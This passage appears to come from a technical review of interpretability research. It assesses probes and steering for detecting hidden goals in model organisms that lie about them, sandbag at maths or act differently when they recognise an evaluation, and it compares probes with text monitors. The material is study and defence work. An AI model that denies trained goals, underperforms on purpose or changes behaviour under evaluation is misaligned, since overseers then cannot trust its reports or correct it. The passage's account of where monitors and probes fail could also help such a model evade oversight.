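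A classifier that doesn't know which model wrote the text will have an average AUROC of exactly 0.5 over the eight models if the denials read the same in every model and all goals come up equally often. For any two goals i and j, it has to rank denials of i above denials of j in the model with goal i, and do the reverse in the model with goal j, so its successes and failures cancel.

The researchers retrained the probes for each of the eight models on the FIBS dataset, which contains 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contain a falsehood. Each falsehood can be recognised from the conversation itself or from common knowledge, and none of the transcripts involves the hidden goals. To score a denial, the researchers removed the model's reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and subtracted the probe's score for the answer "No" from its score for "Yes". If the score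 is purely linear, this subtraction also cancels any constant shift specific to the checkpoint.

The comparison reported for all eight models is each model's self-report, measured as the probability it gives to "No" relative to "Yes" on the same question. The table shows AUROCs for self-report and for the axial probe, a small transformer that takes activations from six layers and many tokens.

| Hidden goal or behaviour | Axial probe | Self-report |
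|---|---|---|
| Promotes animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Overpraises work by AI researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Fabricates citations | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The probe's scores average 0.87, far above the 0.5 that topic alone would give, which is good evidence that the activations contain information about the trained goal. But the median is 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for self-report, so the probe has no clear advantage over asking the model and looking at its output probabilities. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the median share of lies caught is also nearly the same, at 0.40 for the probe and 0.39 for self-report.

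The paper does compare probes with text monitors, but on a different task, where a hidden side task in the system prompt assigned the agents' policy. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors. The monitors read the transcript without the system prompt, while the probed model had the side task in its context, so the probes' small lead has the same weakness as the collusion results.

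For hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that no text monitor can work, because the same denial is a lie from one model and honest from another. That's right as long as the monitor doesn't see the model's reasoning. They kept lies only if a text monitor had flagged the reasoning behind them, and honest denials only if it hadn't, so that monitor would score perfectly by construction if it were shown the reasoning.

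The Bird Labs model provides a negative control because it has its trained goal only with enterprise customers. The weights are the same for enterprise and free customers, and the system prompts differ in one line. For enterprise customers, the probe detected 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 2%. For free customers, it flagged only 2% of the denials at the same threshold. A probe that detected only a trace of the Bird Labs training should have flagged both the lies and the denials. But the AUROC for free customers was 0.745, above the chance level of 0.5, so the topic or some remnant of the goal still affects the score.

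The model that underperforms at maths was the hardest case, with an AUROC of 0.63. The researchers suspect that it doesn't believe it has the goal when the conversation contains no maths. When they added an earlier exchange in which the model answered a maths question badly, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But this put the wrong answer in the transcript, right before the denial, so a text monitor that can do the maths would also have a good chance of detecting the goal. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the activations contain information missing from the text.

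### A marker for evaluation awareness

In the last case, the label changes from prompt to prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that behaves this way, then on edited examples of its own reasoning. The label records whether § appears in the model's answer.

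The researchers tested ten linear probes, an activation oracle, and the Jacobian Lens. The lens translates an activation into scores for words, which lets one compare words about evaluation with words about deployment. They built all three methods on the base model, so none could have learned what § means. The table shows the best version of each method, applied just before the model starts to reason.

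| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user chats) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The probe does fairly well on two of the four datasets and is at chance on the other two, so its median of 0.661 doesn't represent any of them. That median is also somewhat optimistic, because the probe is the best of ten, picked by its score on these same labels.

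These prompts vary, unlike the fixed replies in the secret-word study, so their text can predict the label. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.973, far better than any method in the table. Donnelly and colleagues therefore discount the BBH results.

The § label depends partly on the prompt's format. Across all datasets, § tends to appear on prompts where the base model remarks that the question looks like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly less often where the base model expresses suspicion about the motives behind a request (−0.09). But when the system prompt states that the interaction is not an evaluation, § appears in less than 1% of answers on every dataset, including multiple-choice questions where it otherwise appears almost every time.

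The researchers conclude that current methods can't reliably detect unspoken evaluation awareness. That seems fair for methods that have to transfer from the base model, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the information. The researchers report that resampling the answer rarely changes whether § appears, so the prompt must largely determine it. In principle, a good enough text classifier could therefore predict the label almost perfectly, and so could some function of the activations for the whole prompt. A useful next baseline would be a text classifier trained on some of the datasets and tested on the others, which would show how well wording that carries over between datasets predicts the label.

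## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can beat every baseline the researcher tried and still detect information that has no effect on the model's behaviour. For example, the purchasing agent's activations at the last prompt token may clearly represent the policy, but when the agent writes the supplier's name, attention may retrieve the word "cheapest" directly from the system prompt instead of using that representation. The model might have formed the representation only because it helps with other continuations, such as an answer to "What were you told to do?" To find out whether the orders depend on it, a researcher has to change the activations during a run and see whether the orders change.

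### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations at one layer:

h' = h + α·ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector divided by its length, and α sets the strength and sign. Many researchers use the difference between the two groups' average activations instead of the probe's weights. Ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along the direction:

h' = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

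If h = (2, 1) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along ŵ is h·ŵ = 2. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a component of 5 along ŵ. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a component of 0. The model computes its remaining layers from the changed vector.

Ablating a component by setting it to 0 can favour one policy. If the component averages 6 in "cheapest" runs and 4 in "fastest" runs, setting it to 0 pushes every run far beyond the "fastest" average. Setting it to 5, the midpoint, removes the difference without favouring either policy.

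### Which changes in the orders count as evidence

In the earlier example, the agent buys from the cheapest supplier in 95% of "cheapest" runs and 25% of "fastest" runs. The researcher should steer towards "cheapest" in the "fastest" runs, where the share could rise by up to 75 points, compared with 5 in the "cheapest" runs. Jayabahu faced this kind of limit when steering a model that had learned from rewards to deceive rivals. The model never told rivals the truth even without steering, so the experiment could only detect an increase in truthful answers. Jayabahu found none in 1,000 episodes at any steering strength.

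A rise from 25% to 80% would be good evidence if the effect grows with α and steering the other way moves "cheapest" runs towards the fastest supplier. The lists should also include suppliers that are neither cheap nor fast. If orders spread to those suppliers too, the intervention may simply have disrupted the agent's decision-making.

The test of ablation is whether it narrows the gap between the two policies, which is 70 points here. If the shares fall from 95% and 25% to 75% and 5%, the gap is unchanged, and the ablation has only made the agent less sensitive to price under both policies. A gap near zero would mean that the policy no longer affects the orders.

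### Controls for interventions

Any large enough change to the activations will alter a model's behaviour, so the usual control is to steer with random vectors of the same length. As with random directions used as probes, the average effect of the random vectors is not very informative, so the researcher should check where the effect of the probe's direction falls in the distribution of random effects.

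Even then, equal length is a weak standard. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed one has a standard deviation of about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.017 for 3,584 entries, so random directions are almost perpendicular to the probe's. The later layers may also barely respond to them. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore scaled each direction until it changed the next-token predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, which raised their score by 4.23, against 320 controls of each of three kinds:

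| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Controls at or above 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Random within the eight main axes of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 |
| Rebuilt after shuffling the labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 |

The real direction didn't pass the significance test against the shuffled controls. Each control was built by swapping the positive and negative examples in randomly chosen pairs and recomputing the direction. If most pairs differ along one common line, the recomputed direction tends to lie along that line too, with either sign. All four controls that beat the real direction were close copies of it, with cosines above 0.80, so their success is poor evidence that the real direction is unspecific.

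Directions for unrelated labels are another useful control. For the purchasing agent, one could train a probe to distinguish formal from informal requests and steer along its direction with equal disturbance. If this changes the supplier as often, the effect is not specific to the policy direction. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models along directions for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, and measured the effect of each direction on the other six. Steering changed the probability of the other behaviours by an average absolute value of 0.036 at the most sensitive depth and 0.006 to 0.016 at the others. Directions changed their own behaviour by an average of 0.124, though at different strengths.

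The last control checks general ability. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the estimated loss on three benchmarks within 3 percentage points. At those strengths, accuracy on school maths problems, which weren't among the three benchmarks, still fell by 10.2 points on average, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. For the purchasing agent, the check has to include comparing prices, because an agent that can no longer do this will buy from the cheapest supplier less often even if its policy hasn't changed.

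### Refitting the probe after ablation

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that information may remain in the activations after ablation, so researchers can't infer, as they often do, that the model doesn't need the information if ablation causes a small change, or that it does if the change is large. In every case Jiang checked, a new probe trained on the ablated activations recovered the original accuracy. In one case, accuracy was 1.000 for both the original and the new probe, and in another it was 0.987 for the original and 0.988 for the new one.

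Suppose the activation vector is h = (y, y), where y is +1 for "cheapest" and −1 for "fastest", and the probe uses only the first entry. Ablation leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still recover the policy. The orders change if the later layers use the first entry and stay the same if they use the second. The policy is still available in both cases, so the experiment can't show whether the agent needs it.

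Jiang instead removes one direction, trains a new probe, removes that probe's direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. As a control, Jiang removes the same number of random directions. Jiang tested this on small networks trained for formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. On this task and one about permutations, removing a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets eliminated at most 3.9%.

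These results show that ablating one direction can miss a strong dependence. They are weaker evidence about how often models use what probes find. In Jiang's tasks the probed quantity is also the correct output, and on these two the removal was mostly at the last layer, so a large loss is unsurprising. A policy is less directly related to the output than the quantity probed in these tasks.

Complete removal may also be impractical in larger models. In fine-tuned language models with 768 entries per vector, Jiang removed up to 256 directions, but linear probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. If the policy is in the prompt, removing it from the activations at one token position isn't enough, because attention can copy it back from other positions.

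### The parts of a probe that affect behaviour

A probe's direction may combine features that affect behaviour with features that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for whether a statement is true, using Gemma-2-9B instructed to answer incorrectly. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

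Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference is partly due to selection, since the first group was chosen for its influence on the answer. But the small effect of the probe-only features suggests that much of the probe's direction has little effect on the model's answers.

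In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and four flipped the other way. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of a signal for truth, but the result would look the same if the features simply favoured the word "True".

### Moving the concept or the answer letter

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested for this kind of confusion by changing the answer options after fixing the direction. Their main task was to classify behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. They built directions, such as one from taboo to expected, using prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, and then reassigned the letters. The taboo-to-expected direction should now favour whichever letter means "expected" if it represents the concept, but should still favour C if it represents the answer format.

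The table shows how far steering shifted the models' preferences, measured as a difference in log-likelihood, after subtracting the effect of random directions. The figures are averages over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three pairs of concepts.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
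| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result, so we can't tell from the 4.63 which is right. With each new assignment, the shift followed the letter more than the meaning. However, a direction that only raised one letter and lowered another by the same amount would produce an average shift in meaning of about −1.5 in the second and third rows and zero in the last three. The measured values are mostly higher, so the directions probably carried some meaning too.

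The effect almost vanished when Gao and colleagues built the direction from activations at the end of the situation's description, before the answer options appeared. It also varied between models and tasks. In a larger test that also changed the order of the options, Qwen2.5-7B followed the options' meaning more than their letters, and on another set of moral judgments the meaning dominated overall.

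The same problem could easily affect the purchasing agent. If the cheapest supplier was usually option A when the researcher built the direction, steering might just make the agent order option A more often. The researcher should shuffle the suppliers and let the agent place real orders. Gao and colleagues found that a published direction for refusal had a large effect on Llama-2 models' multiple-choice scores but no clear effect on their written answers.

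### When steering changes nothing

In a forum post, an experimenter tested whether a direction for evaluation awareness causes sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Prompts were labelled by whether they were framed as an evaluation or as ordinary use, and each framing appeared in both benchmark and natural formats. At layer 12, the direction separated evaluation from ordinary use in new framings with an AUROC of 0.898. But steering along it while the model was under a sandbagging prompt changed accuracy on 300 questions by only 1.8 percentage points, which wasn't significantly more than steering along 24 random directions did. At layer 24, steering changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but the change was opposite to the prediction, and the experimenter couldn't distinguish it from the effect of random steering.

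The experimenter concludes that the direction detects the framing but doesn't cause sandbagging at the strengths tested, and acknowledges that the steering was gentle. On harmless prompts, the steering changed the model's predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001, roughly a hundredth of the disturbance that Luo and colleagues used, though the two measurements aren't strictly comparable. The sandbagging also came from a prompt, and if that prompt simply asked for bad answers, the model's behaviour wouldn't need to depend on whether it was being evaluated.

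The chosen layer can also be wrong. Raj found that steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 and at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. A high probe score doesn't reliably identify the right layer. In Jiang's pretrained models, the layer with the best probe was never the one where ablation did the most damage. A clear separation between two groups of activations doesn't guarantee strong steering either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared separation with steering strength across 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship.

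A positive control helps interpret a null result because it shows whether the intervention can change anything related to the label. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, probed Gemma 3 4B for whether an earlier gain or loss was settled or still open, which affects how much people gamble. The probe's direction distinguished the two cases on new prompts, but steering along it left the median wager unchanged. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, on a scale up to 1,000, in both steering directions.

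As a positive control, Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether the outcome was settled. Steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, so it is a poor test of whether the information affects wagers. They conclude only that a successful probe is insufficient evidence that the model uses the information.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) reports a broader null result. The label was behavioural and marked whether a wrong answer was to a medical question that Llama-3.1-8B usually gets right. Liu tried 29 combinations of steering method, layer and strength on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. A positive control with refusal worked, so the code was probably sound. Steering alone would have made the information look unused, but erasing the label's linear trace from the activations lowered accuracy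 by 3.6 points, while random erasures had almost no effect. The model evidently depended on something in that part of the activations. It may have been a more general signal of correctness, since 88% of the label's direction overlapped with the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones.

Steering can also work on a policy assigned by training. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints in its Python code when it is being evaluated. They built a steering vector from the model as it was before this training, and adding the vector made the trained model behave during evaluations as it would in deployment. The later training can't have produced the vector, so this is good evidence that the policy responds to a representation the model already had.

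Even successful steering shows only that changing the activations can change the behaviour. Jiang cites earlier work in which an intervention worked through an otherwise dormant pathway. Testing whether the model normally relies on the representation would also require removing it, confirming with a new probe that it is gone, and checking whether type hints become equally common in evaluations and deployment.
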